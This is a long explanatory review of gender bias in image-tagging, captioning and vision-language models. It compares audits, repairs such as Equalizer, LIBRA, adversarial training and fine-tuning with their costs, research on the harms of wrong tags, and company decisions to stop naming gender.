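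Looking only at the top of a ranking exaggerates small differences. Suppose scores for "nurse" follow a bell curve for each gender, and women's faces score half a standard deviation higher on average. A randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man only 64% of the time, but women make up about 80% of the top 1% of faces.

For some roles, the results are also hard to explain as models simply reproducing the real share of men and women in each job. For "dermatologist", men were 78% of the top faces in one of OpenAI's CLIP models and 24% in another, so at most one of the two can match the real workforce.

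*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compared 220 faces with phrases for jobs and activities in four CLIP-type models. The average association with gender was about twice the average with shuffled gender labels. The paper's breakdown by type of work is unreliable because several estimates fall outside their own confidence intervals.

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, asked five small open models to choose one of 32 jobs for each of 420 faces "despite the limited context", and to give reasons. The models assigned "homemaker" and "social worker" mostly to women, and "business owner" mostly to men. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a smile as the reason for labeling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker, which suggests that it generated the reason to fit the answer.

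None of these audits measures tagging errors in real scenes. A face alone has no correct job tag, and ranking faces for one job is a different task from ranking jobs for one picture. Suppose a woman's face has a similarity of 0.22 to "nurse" and 0.24 to "doctor", and a man's has 0.20 and 0.25. A search for "nurse" would return the woman first, but a system choosing between the two tags would tag both as doctors.

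In a workplace photograph, uniforms and tools may also affect a model's guess more than the person's gender does. Girrbach and colleagues tested their models on pictures of people in 11 jobs, and each family of models identified the job correctly at least 86% of the time on average. That figure combines men and women, so the models could still make more errors on female doctors than on male ones.

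Counting such errors requires real photographs labelled with both the person's role and their perceived gender. *FACET* (2023) provides both labels for 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures, with roles such as hairdresser and farmer.

Huang and colleagues' test was closer to everyday tagging than the face audits are. They had each model describe 700 web photographs, 16 times each. The photographs showed equal numbers of women and men in each of seven jobs, including doctor and nurse. Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.6 used "doctor" significantly more often for men. LLaVA-1.6 used "nurses" more often for women, as Midjourney's description tool did with "nurse". Neither word was among the ten most gendered words for GPT-4V or GPT-4o. Since the jobs were balanced, a model that named them accurately would have used each word about equally for both genders. But the counts could also be uneven because the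 scenes differed or because a model left out women's jobs more often, so we can't tell from the counts how many female doctors a model called nurses.

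## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Developers can change the training pictures, the training procedure or the finished system's output. Balancing the number of women and men in the pictures helped a simple doctor-nurse classifier but has done almost nothing for captioning. Changes to the training procedure have cut wrong gender words for women by more than half, but the captions became vaguer and, by one measure, their other words became more stereotyped. Repairs for recent vision-language models reduce measured bias, often by making the models worse at unrelated tasks.

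### Balancing the training pictures

Evening up the numbers is the obvious repair for a collection with three men to every woman, but it made little difference when Burns and colleagues tried it. They sampled pictures of women more often during training. The captioning model's overall rate of wrong gender words went from 12.83% to 12.85%, and on a test set with equal numbers of men and women it fell from 19.30% to 18.30%.

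Sampling women more often doesn't change the share of women shown with each object. Suppose a collection shows 900 men, 90 of them with snowboards, and 300 women, 10 with snowboards. Snowboards appear with 10% of the men and 3.3% of the women. Using every picture of a woman three times in training gives 900 women, 30 with snowboards, which is still 3.3%. The chance that an unclear figure on a snowboard is a man drops from 90% to 75%, so "man" remains the best guess.

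In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced each label separately. They removed pictures until neither gender outnumbered the other by more than a chosen ratio for any object in COCO or activity in imSitu. Then they trained networks to tag the objects or activities, but not the person's gender.

To measure bias, they trained another network, which they call an attacker, to guess the person's gender from the tags alone. Its accuracy is the "leakage", and random guessing gives 50%. Correct tags also leak some gender, since COCO's pictures of plates, for example, show more women than men. The researchers therefore ran an attacker on the true labels as well, after adding enough random errors to match the tagging network's accuracy. Amplification is the difference between the two:

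Δ = leakage from the model's tags − leakage from equally inaccurate true labels

| Largest gender ratio for any COCO object | Training pictures | Leakage, model | Leakage, true labels with errors | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 22,826 | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| 3 : 1 | 17,474 | 67.78% | 57.50% | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| 2 : 1 | 15,473 | 64.45% | 54.72% | 9.73 | 51.95 |
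| About 1 : 1 | 6,156 | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 | 42.89 |

Balancing the data discarded 73% of the pictures and made the tags much less accurate, while amplification stayed about the same. On imSitu, it rose slightly, from 20.47 to 21.63.

Wang and colleagues think the networks still use unlabelled features that correlate with gender. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a network may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women across the whole collection, so the network will tag too many women as "cooking" even if the cooking pictures show equal numbers of men and women.

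A developer could label children too, but the list of things to label has no natural end. COCO labels 79 kinds of object besides people, which makes 3,081 possible pairs, and a collection can be balanced for each object but still skewed for pairs of objects. Colours, poses and backgrounds have no labels.

The attacker received the network's raw score for every label, but only yes-or-no values for the true labels. Raw scores contain more detail about a picture, which may account for part of the ten points. The study is good evidence that gender information remains in a network's output even when the labels are balanced. But leakage doesn't measure how many tags are wrong, and the study doesn't report how many women got the wrong activity because of it.

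Balancing is more likely to work in a task with two labels, and in the doctor-nurse experiment it raised accuracy from 82% to 90%. It only requires adjusting the share of women among the doctors and among the nurses. Once those shares are equal, neither gender nor any cue that merely reveals it, such as hair length, helps predict the job. Balancing is harder for a captioning model, because the model has to name the gender and hundreds of things in the scene can help predict it.

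Equal numbers of each group within one label are not enough to prevent bias. Burns and colleagues cite a study in which Black and white people appeared about equally often in basketball pictures, yet classifiers learned to treat the presence of a Black person as evidence of basketball. One explanation is that white people greatly outnumbered Black people in the rest of the collection. The ratio between groups has to be the same for every label, even if it is not one to one.

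### Training a tagger to ignore gender

If the pictures can't be balanced, a developer can try to stop the network from using gender. Wang and colleagues did this with adversarial training, in which two networks compete. A "critic" tries to guess the person's gender from the tagging network's internal features. The tagging network learns to tag correctly while making the critic fail:

loss = tagging loss − λ × critic's loss

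The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to hide gender. In the best version, the critic worked on features from the last convolutional layer. On COCO, amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57, and F1 fell by only 1.2 points. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.47 to 6.63, and F1 fell by 2.3 points.

Covering up the people worked less well. Blacking out faces barely changed amplification on COCO (9.29), which suggests that most of the gender information was outside the face. Blacking out the whole rectangle around each person lowered amplification to 5.29, but F1 dropped to 41.81 because the rectangles also hid the objects people were holding.

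Adversarial training targets gender-to-role errors, and its gains are large relative to the losses. But it needs a gender label for every training picture, and it doesn't remove all the gender information. A newly trained attacker model could still predict gender correctly from the COCO tags 64.9% of the time, compared with an expected 60.4%.

### Equalizer

Hiding gender from the network doesn't work for captions that are supposed to mention it. Burns and colleagues instead designed Equalizer to base its gender words on the person rather than the surroundings, by adding two terms to the ordinary training loss.

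The "appearance confusion loss" applies to copies of the training pictures with each person's outline filled in. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the model pays a penalty for preferring either word:

confusion loss = | p(woman | masked picture) − p(man | masked picture) |

The "confident loss" applies to the original pictures. If the human caption has "woman", it is

confident loss = p(man | picture) ÷ [p(woman | picture) + ε]

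where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For "man", the two probabilities swap places. Suppose a model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The confident loss is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the probabilities were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, so the model can favour "person" without a penalty from this term. The total is

loss = caption loss + 10 × confusion loss + confident loss

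The table shows the share of captions that contain each kind of word. One row covers a simpler repair that multiplies the ordinary penalty on gender words by ten.

| Model | Women: right word | Women: wrong word | Women: neutral | Men: right word | Men: wrong word | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.28% | 34.11% | 19.61% | 75.05% | 4.23% | 20.72% |
| Tenfold penalty on gender words | 60.59% | 29.82% | 9.58% | 87.84% | 6.98% | 5.17% |
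| Confusion loss only | 46.03% | 24.84% | 29.13% | 61.11% | 3.47% | 35.42% |
| Confident loss only | 56.18% | 16.02% | 27.81% | 67.58% | 4.15% | 28.26% |
| Equalizer (both) | 57.38% | 12.99% | 29.63% | 59.02% | 4.61% | 36.37% |

Equalizer used the wrong gender word for 12.99% of women, down from 34.11%. About half of that improvement came from using the correct gender word more often, and half from using neutral words more often. Among captions that named a gender, the error rate for women fell from 42% to 18%.

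Equalizer lost accuracy mainly on men. The share of men given the right gender word fell from 75.05% to 59.02%, nearly all of it because the model used neutral words instead. Whether this is a loss depends on the picture. When at least three of the five human captions mentioned gender, Equalizer matched the human choice of "man", "woman" or a neutral word more often than the other models did. When only one human caption mentioned gender, it did worse because it tended to write "person", though the other four captions had also left gender out.

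The confident loss accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it reduced the error rate for women to 16.02%, and the model still labelled 67.58% of men correctly. It needs no outlines of people, which COCO supplies but most collections lack. A developer without outlines could use a program that detects people, or perhaps skip the confusion loss and accept three more errors per hundred women.

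Equalizer also scored slightly lower on METEOR, a standard measure of agreement with human captions (24.3, down from 25.2). Burns and colleagues suggest that METEOR penalises neutral words where people wrote gendered ones.

Equalizer, a model from the paper *Women also Snowboard*, had a lower error rate than the baseline for some objects and a higher one for others. On snowboard pictures its error rate was slightly higher, at 8.1% compared with 7.3%, and on baseball pictures it was 11.3% compared with 7.2%. The error rate fell substantially for pictures with umbrellas (30.3% to 17.6%), kitchens (27.7% to 18.1%) and tables (20.0% to 11.9%).

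Most snowboarders in COCO are probably men, so Equalizer may have corrected some women while mislabeling more men as women. Its ratio of women to men in snowboard captions moved closer to the ratio in human captions. With the confident loss alone, the error rate on snowboards was only 3.1%, which suggests that the confusion loss caused the errors there. Snowboarders often wear bulky clothes and goggles, so a model that has learned to ignore the slope has few other cues to their gender.

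### Constraints on a whole set of predictions

A developer who can't retrain a model may still be able to adjust its answers. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2017, along with their measure of bias amplification. It requires men's share of the people tagged with each activity or object to stay close to their share in the training pictures:

b − 0.05 ≤ men ÷ (men + women) ≤ b + 0.05

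Here b is the training share, and the counts cover every picture in the test set. The program first tags all the pictures as usual. If "cooking" has too few men, it slightly raises the score of "man, cooking" and lowers that of "woman, cooking" for every picture, then tags the whole set again. It repeats this up to 100 times, with larger adjustments for activities that remain outside their range. This mostly changes tags where the two scores were already close.

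Average amplification fell by 47.5% on COCO (from 0.040 to 0.021) and by 40.5% on imSitu (from 0.042 to 0.025). Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 45.40% to 45.38% on COCO and from 24.14% to 24.01% on imSitu. Many activities did not reach their range. For example, men's share of the cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still far below the 33% in the training pictures.

The method needs all the test pictures at once, so it cannot help an app that describes a single photograph. It also assumes that new pictures have the same gender mix as the training pictures. If men are 90% of the snowboarders in the training pictures and someone uploads 100 photographs of a women's snowboarding team, the rule would require the program to tag the snowboarder as a man in at least 85 of them.

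Even on suitable pictures, the method corrects only totals, so it could reach the right share of male cooks by changing the tags of the wrong people. Wang and colleagues also tested it with their attacker and found that it did not reduce amplification on COCO (12.85 before, 13.15 after), whereas adversarial training brought the same model down to 4.81. On COCO, moving the model's threshold for "man" reduced the 2017 measure more than the constraints did.

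### When a better gender word makes the rest worse

Equalizer's two losses act only on the gender word. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) examined the rest of the caption. They replaced every gender word with a blank and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the remaining words. If men and women got the same descriptions, the classifier would do no better than chance.

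Their score, LIC, gives the classifier credit for a right answer in proportion to its confidence:

LIC = average credit on the model's captions − average credit on human captions

A wrong answer scores 0, and a classifier that can only guess is right half the time with 50% confidence, so its average score is 25 out of 100. Before scoring the human captions, the researchers blanked out words that the model never used, because people use a wider vocabulary than the model.

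Equalizer reduced wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7% in this test, but LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine models. Average credit was about 39.5 for human captions, 46.7 for the baseline and 51.3 for Equalizer. LIC also rose when the researchers built the classifier on two versions of another language model, so the increase doesn't seem to depend on one particular classifier.

In an example from their later work, correcting the gender did not make the whole caption accurate. The baseline caption for an image of a woman in the water was "a man and a baby elephant". Equalizer's caption got the gender right, but read "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

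A higher LIC need not mean that Equalizer learned stronger stereotypes. Suppose that in two models, the other words in a caption match the stereotype for its gender word 80% of the time. If the first model gets the gender word right for 70% of people, a classifier that guesses gender from the other words will be right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the time. If the second model gets it right for 90%, the classifier will be right 74% of the time. The classifier improves only because the second model gets more gender words right, since both models link gender words to stereotypes equally strongly. Hirota and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real strengthening of stereotypes.

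If an older model described a woman as a man in a suit, the repaired model may describe her as a woman in a dress when she is wearing neither. A developer who fixes context-to-gender errors should expect some gender-to-role errors to replace them, unless the repair also covers the rest of the caption.

The source of those words is harder to establish. When the researchers hid both the person and the object most strongly linked with gender, the average credit for the captioning model OSCAR fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still well above 25. They conclude that the language side of the model produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene was visible, and other researchers have shown that backgrounds alone reveal a good deal about gender. Some of the remaining bias therefore probably comes from the pictures.

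### Editing captions for both errors

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, tried to repair both errors with LIBRA, a separate program that rewrites finished captions. To train it, they deliberately made human captions worse in two ways:

- They looked for captions whose other words suggested the wrong gender, such as a woman wearing a tie, and swapped the gender word to fit the stereotype.
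- They had a language model replace some of the other words, and kept the new caption only if it made the person's gender easier to guess.

LIBRA then learned to recover the original caption from the picture and the damaged version. Once trained, it can edit the output of any captioning model without retraining that model.

| Model | Wrong gender word | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.6% | 1.4 |
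| With Equalizer | 7.8% | 6.8 |
| With LIBRA | 5.1% | 0.4 |

The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least for this old baseline. Hirota and colleagues also applied LIBRA to nine captioning models. LIC fell for all nine, and the rate of wrong gender words fell for seven. That rate rose for the two models that had started with the lowest rates, from 3.0% to 4.6% for OSCAR and from 3.5% to 4.1% for GRIT.

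Before LIBRA edited their captions, the nine models had error rates from 3.0% to 23.6%. Afterward, all nine were between 3.9% and 5.7%, which looks like LIBRA's own error rate. An editor helps only captioning models that make more errors than it does, so LIBRA would probably add mistakes to the captions of current models, most of which use the wrong gender word for fewer than 1% of people in clear pictures.

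Some of OSCAR's extra errors were on people whose gender was hard to see. OSCAR called one such skateboarder "a man", which matched the human label, and LIBRA changed this to "a girl". OSCAR's guess was probably based on the skateboard, since over 90% of COCO's skateboarders are men. The edit removed a stereotype but made the caption wrong, and "a person" would have avoided both problems.

Part of LIBRA's effect on LIC comes from having any editor at all. An editor trained on randomly altered captions, without selecting for stereotypes, lowered LIC for the UpDn model from 4.7 to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for LIBRA. Of the two editors, only LIBRA reduced wrong gender words.

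For the better captioning models, LIBRA lowered scores that compare captions with ones written by people. These scores partly reward stereotypes. For example, LIBRA changed a man "standing" by a truck to "posing", a word annotators use mostly for women. The new word was also accurate, but one score fell from 79.6 to 47.5. On a measure that compares the caption directly with the picture, scores stayed about the same or improved.

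### Repairs for vision-language models

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compares several repairs on five open models. The researchers used the same kind of questions as in their test of 22 models, about jobs, traits and skills that the pictures gave no grounds to decide. They trained the models to be evenly split between "yes" and "no":

loss = | p(yes) − 0.5 | + | p(no) − 0.5 |

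Four of the repairs use this loss. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the main layers of the language model. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Prompt tuning trains only 20 vectors, which are placed before the question. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that contribute most to the bias and least to performance on a general test. A fifth repair needs no training and adds an instruction, such as a reminder not to judge people by their gender.

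The table shows the average share of jobs for which a model's "yes" answers differed significantly between women and men. Training used half of the jobs, and this test used the other half. MMBench and MME are general tests of image understanding.

| Repair | Jobs with a gender gap | Change in MMBench score | Change in MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | – | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 41% | −10.9% | −2.5% |
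| LoRA | 38% | −9.6% | −13.6% |
| Pruning 10% | 33% | −35.4% | −16.9% |
| Pruning 50% | 31% | −91.9% | −51.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 29% | −24.0% | −17.1% |
| Prompt tuning | 15% | −59.2% | −57.0% |

Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, with LoRA for developers who want to keep more of the model's abilities. The case for LoRA is weaker for jobs than for traits and skills, because a plain instruction worked nearly as well for jobs and lowered the MME score less. Pruning seems a poor choice, since deleting half of the language model ruined it and removed hardly more bias than deleting a tenth.

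The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the job gaps in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five, but increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, so a developer should measure a model's bias before trying to remove it.

The training loss also rewards giving "yes" and "no" equal probabilities on unanswerable questions, even though "unsure" was an option and would be the best answer. In the researchers' examples, the repaired models spread their probability almost evenly over all three answers. Gender gaps shrink when every answer moves towards chance, even if the model still associates women with nursing. The researchers did not report whether the repaired models could still recognise a doctor in a workplace photograph, as a tagging system must.

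Another approach suppresses gender information inside the model while it runs, without changing the weights. Xiang and colleagues note that the few such methods for vision-language models have had inconsistent effects across tasks. Removing the gender direction from Qwen2-VL's picture vectors made the model default to "male" for faceless nurses rather than become neutral.

#### Neutral captions in training

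A developer could also teach a model neutral wording before anyone adapts it to a task. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues tried this on LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, precursors of today's vision-language models, in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023). They trained each model for one more pass through a set of captions, gradually replacing words such as "woman" and "sister" with "person" and "sibling" until every caption was neutral.

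When filling in a missing word for a person, one version of LXMERT chose a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. It could still use gendered words. The models' accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, stayed about the same or improved. For most models, the gaps between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender shrank. Most models got slightly worse at finding the picture that matched a caption. For BLIP, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 86.9%.

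The effect did not carry over reliably to later training. After Cabello and colleagues adapted the models to answer questions, bias amplification on one test was lower for a neutral version of ALBEF but higher for the neutral version of BLIP. When they searched with captions that mentioned no gender, all the models still returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women. They ran most of these tests only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

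#### Generated pictures as examples

The recent repair that needs the fewest resources changes the worked examples that developers put in a prompt. When those examples show only one gender, some models do worse on the other. Xiang and colleagues tried to weaken this effect by replacing the example photographs with images that FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from the photographs' captions. They kept the same captions in the prompt.

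Among captions that named a gender, the best result was for Phi-3.5 with eight female examples, where the gap between men's and women's error rates fell from 2.53 points to 1.63 with FLUX. For Idefics3 with eight male examples, the gap fell from 2.87 points to 2.75 with FLUX and to 2.57 with Stable Diffusion. Most of the other changes were a few tenths of a point or less, and some widened the gap. Captions still matched their pictures about as well as before, but most models' captions named a gender less often.

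Choosing balanced examples seems more useful than generating artificial ones. With eight real photographs as examples, Phi-3.5's gap over all captions was 1.88 points when the photographs showed only men and 0.75 when they showed equal numbers of men and women. With no examples, the gap was 0.09, but the captions were about twice as long and less like COCO's. Xiang and colleagues did not test generated pictures in a balanced set, so the two repairs might work better together.

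### Gains and costs compared

The studies used different models, pictures and measures, so the sizes of the gains in this table are not comparable between rows.

| Repair | Error addressed | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women in caption training | Context-to-gender | None: errors 12.83% before, 12.85% after | Object pairings remain |
| Balancing every COCO object by gender | Gender-to-role | None: amplification 9.93 before, 10.37 after | 73% fewer pictures; F1 53.75 to 42.89 |
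| Balancing doctors and nurses by gender | Gender-to-role | Accuracy 82% to 90% | New pictures; shown only for two labels |
| Adversarial training | Gender-to-role | Amplification 9.93 to 4.57 (COCO) | F1 53.75 to 52.54; needs gender labels |
| Equalizer | Context-to-gender | Women with wrong word: 34.11% to 12.99% | Men with right word: 75.05% to 59.02%; LIC 7.2 to 11.8 |
| Corpus-level constraints | Skewed pairs of gender and role or object | Amplification down 47.5% (COCO) and 40.5% (imSitu) | Needs the whole test set and a known gender mix |
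| LIBRA | Both | Wrong words 14.6% to 5.1%; LIC 1.4 to 0.4 | More wrong words for the two most accurate models |
| Full fine-tuning | Gender-to-role | Jobs with a gender gap: 56% to 29% | MMBench down 24.0%; more bias in one model |
| LoRA | Gender-to-role | Jobs with a gender gap: 56% to 38% | MMBench down 9.6% |
| Pruning 10% | Gender-to-role | Jobs with a gender gap: 56% to 33% | MMBench down 35.4% |
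| Gender-neutral pretraining | Context-to-gender | Neutral words about 20% to 37% (LXMERT) | Slightly worse picture search; no reliable effect after further training |
| Generated example pictures | Context-to-gender | Gap between men and women down by at most 0.9 points | Fewer captions name a gender |

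## Who is harmed, and should a tagging system name gender at all?

The harm from a wrong tag depends on how people and programs use it. Tagging systems support photo search and describe pictures for blind people. Websites also use them to find pictures that break their rules, researchers use tags as data, and developers train new models on captions that older models wrote.

### One wrong tag in a search for "doctor"

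Suppose a hospital's picture library has 100 photographs each of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. The hospital tags them with the most skewed of Tong and Kagal's classifiers, which had seen only male doctors and female nurses in training. At the accuracy they measured, two searches would return these pictures:

| 100 pictures each of | Search for "doctor" | Search for "nurse" |
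|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 81 | 19 |
| Female doctors | 63 | 37 |
| Male nurses | 43 | 57 |
| Female nurses | 22 | 78 |

The search for "doctor" misses 37 of the female doctors and 19 of the male ones. It also returns 43 male nurses, so women are only 41% of the people in the results. An editor choosing a picture for a brochure may spot a nurse among the doctors but can't see which female doctors the search missed. If the page has room for only a few pictures, the wrong ones also displace correct ones.

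If a captioning system labels a female snowboarder "a man", a search for "woman snowboarding" may miss the photo, though a search for "snowboard" still finds it. A blind person who hears the caption has no easy way to check it.

### Kinds of harm

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, argue that tagging systems mainly cause representational harm, which means they affect how people see a social group and so its standing in society. On this view, tagging a female doctor "nurse" harms women as a group, even if she never sees the tag and nobody loses a job or a loan because of it.

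Katzman and colleagues describe four such harms. Stereotyping includes the doctor-nurse and snowboarder-man errors, and accurate tags applied unevenly, such as those in the audit of Congress portraits. Demeaning tags suggest that a group deserves less respect, for example when a system calls people of one race "beautiful" less often than others. Erasure occurs when a system leaves out a group or something important to it. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of women marching for the vote that gets only the tags "people", "walking" and "street".

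The remaining harm is reifying, which means treating a social group as natural, fixed and visible. A system that sorts everyone into men and women does this even if it scores 100% on an accuracy test, because the test is built on the same assumption that gender can be read from a picture.

They treat denying people the chance to identify themselves as a separate harm, because it affects particular individuals. The system assigns someone a gender without asking, and may have no tag for the correct one. If it does this repeatedly, it can also contribute to all four group harms. For example, a system with no tag for non-binary people erases them as a group.

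The obvious remedies for these harms conflict. One is to remove gender tags to avoid reifying gender, and the other is to provide them and apply them correctly to avoid erasure. Removing the word "women" from the picture of the march would protect the marchers from a wrong guess, but also hide what the march was about.

### Which errors people mind

This taxonomy is an argument about what counts as harm, and Katzman and colleagues did not measure how people react to wrong tags. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured these reactions for photo search in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*. They studied false positives, in which a system reports an object that isn't in the picture, such as an oven in a photograph of a woman. Their participants were online workers, with equal numbers of women and men in each study.

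In a first study, 80 people judged which of COCO's 80 object types Americans stereotypically associate with men or women, with about 20 people judging each object. A majority saw a stereotype for only 13 objects, including handbags and ovens for women, and ties and trucks for men. Nobody linked keyboards with either gender, although research on bias amplification had used them as an example. Only 6 of 18 people linked snowboards with men. A female snowboarder may still mind being called a man, but perhaps more because the word is wrong than because of any belief about snowboards.

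In the next experiment, 600 people each looked at a page of search results and imagined that it came from their own phone. One version showed a search for "oven" with five correct pictures and three pictures of women without ovens. Another replaced the three women with men. A third kept the women but changed the search to "bowl", since the five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl. Another version used hair dryers and toothbrushes. The mistakes were real errors by an image model.

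Participants then tagged and captioned other pictures and answered questions about who uses ovens, how competent women are and how they felt about women. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

Three mistakes on one page is very little exposure, so that result doesn't show that such errors are harmless. The researchers suspect that any effects build up over a long time. Kay and colleagues did find a small effect on beliefs, but they varied the gender mix of the search results instead of adding errors.

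The effects on how people felt were clearer. In one study, 100 people rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate how far errors involving a wider range of objects provoked feelings such as upset, irritation, shame or distress. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that fit a stereotype, such as associating an oven with a woman, than two other kinds of error.

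| Stereotyped error compared with | Women (study of 100) | Men (study of 100) | Women (study of 300) | Men (study of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral error (bowl with a woman) | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Error against the stereotype (oven with a man) | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Women minded the stereotyped errors most in both studies. In the larger one, men were more bothered by errors that went against a stereotype. The differences were real but modest, around one point or less on a ten-point scale.

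Most of the men's reaction came from errors involving clothing and cosmetics. Of the 40 stereotyped objects in the larger study, 13 were things people wear, such as lipstick or a football helmet. For the other 27, women rated stereotyped errors 0.49 points worse than errors against the stereotype, and men rated the two almost the same. For the wearable objects, the published estimates imply that men rated errors against the stereotype nearly one point worse than stereotyped ones, and that women also rated them about 0.2 points worse. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers themselves decided which objects counted as wearable.

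Wang and colleagues suggest that a lipstick tag on a man may provoke anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and that developers should give such reactions less weight. This may be right, but the ratings alone can't justify it. A developer who discounts men's distress while accepting women's has to judge which feelings deserve protection, and can't simply minimise the total harm that people report.

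The experiments also did not test the doctor-nurse or snowboarder-man errors, because participants judged wrong object tags rather than wrong jobs or gender words. The sample had no separate group of non-binary people, for whom a wrong gender word may matter most.

### The case for withholding gender words

Some companies decided not to name gender. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* reported in February 2020 that Google's Cloud Vision would stop using labels such as "man" and "woman" and call everyone a "person". Google told VentureBeat that it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" (*Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). It also cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Frederike Kaltheuner, an expert on AI bias quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Google AI tool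 to no longer label people in photos* (2020), welcomed the change because sorting people into male and female assumes that gender is binary.

Facebook had made a similar choice for the automatic photo descriptions it introduced for blind users in 2016. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, reconstructed the policy from public statements. Facebook had people identify the prominent things in 200,000 photographs, took the 200 most frequent, and dropped 103 of them, including all words for gender. It argued that gender is more personal and culture-dependent than a photograph can show. It also worried that, because blind users could not check a description, they might repeat a wrong or offensive tag to the person in the picture.

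Microsoft followed in 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face-analysis service would stop inferring gender, age and emotional states. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using these features, according to a Microsoft notice. Biometric Update's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis* reported that the company was concerned about bias and inaccuracy.

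More accurate models address only one of the two reasons for not tagging gender. Recent models make few errors on clear photographs, which weakens the objection about accuracy. Google's objection, that gender can't be inferred from appearance, would still apply to a model that always agreed with human annotators, because they also judge by appearance. A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for transgender people, and a system with only two gender words is wrong about every non-binary person it uses them for.

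### What blind people want to know

The people who depend most on image descriptions often want to know the gender of the people pictured. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about pictures from seven kinds of source, including news, shopping and dating sites. For five of the seven, at least one participant wanted gender included. This doesn't show how many people wanted it, but it does show that whether they want it depends on where the picture appears. According to Microsoft's account of the study, one participant wanted to know the race and gender of the board members pictured on an employer's website.

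Withholding such information can put blind people at a disadvantage. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also non-binary, transgender, Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. One participant had argued online with an activist who accused him of talking to her like a typical man. He hadn't known she was a woman, which sighted users might have guessed from her profile picture. Nineteen of the 25 said that information about people's appearance was extremely important when a conversation was about identity.

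Thirteen of these people, including nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants, said that misrepresentation by others had seriously affected them. One person, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on photographs of themselves. The app described them sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

Bennett and colleagues asked participants about AI descriptions of race, gender and disability. Six favoured releasing them despite the risk of errors, nine wanted to wait for improvements, and ten doubted that AI should describe these traits at all. They agreed much more on the wording. Twenty-four preferred concrete details, such as hair and clothing, to identity words when the describer couldn't confirm someone's identity. Twenty-four also wanted people to control how AI described them, for example by letting a site use the pronouns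 in their profile.

Museums already use a version of this approach. Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's policy with the guidelines of two American museums, both of which use "person" by default. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago allows a gender word if gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". The Cooper Hewitt design museum also allows one if gender is "clearly performed", even if nobody has verified it. Museum staff can look up the person in a portrait, which Facebook could not do for the 350 million pictures people uploaded each day.

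Describing only visible details does not entirely avoid the problem. Hanley and colleagues point out that a listener who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may treat the polish as a sign of gender, while a sighted person would see many other cues. The system also still selects which details to include, and if it mentions hair and jewellery for women but equipment for men, it repeats the pattern in the Congress portraits without using a gender word.

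### What changes when the word disappears

A tagging system that never uses gender words can't output the snowboarder-man error or misgender the people it describes. The model may still have gender associations, though. Several recent models described faceless workers neutrally, but called most of the hairdressers male when researchers made them choose a gender.

Removing gender words from the tags would not affect the doctor-nurse error, because neither "doctor" nor "nurse" is a gender word. The same 37 female doctors would still be missing from the hospital's search results.

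For captions, the effect of removing gendered words depends on how the developer does it. A model that writes "person" from the start at least avoids letting the word "woman" influence the rest of the caption. But if a model writes "a woman in a red dress" because it associates women with dresses, a filter that replaces "woman" with "person" in the finished caption still leaves the dress in place.

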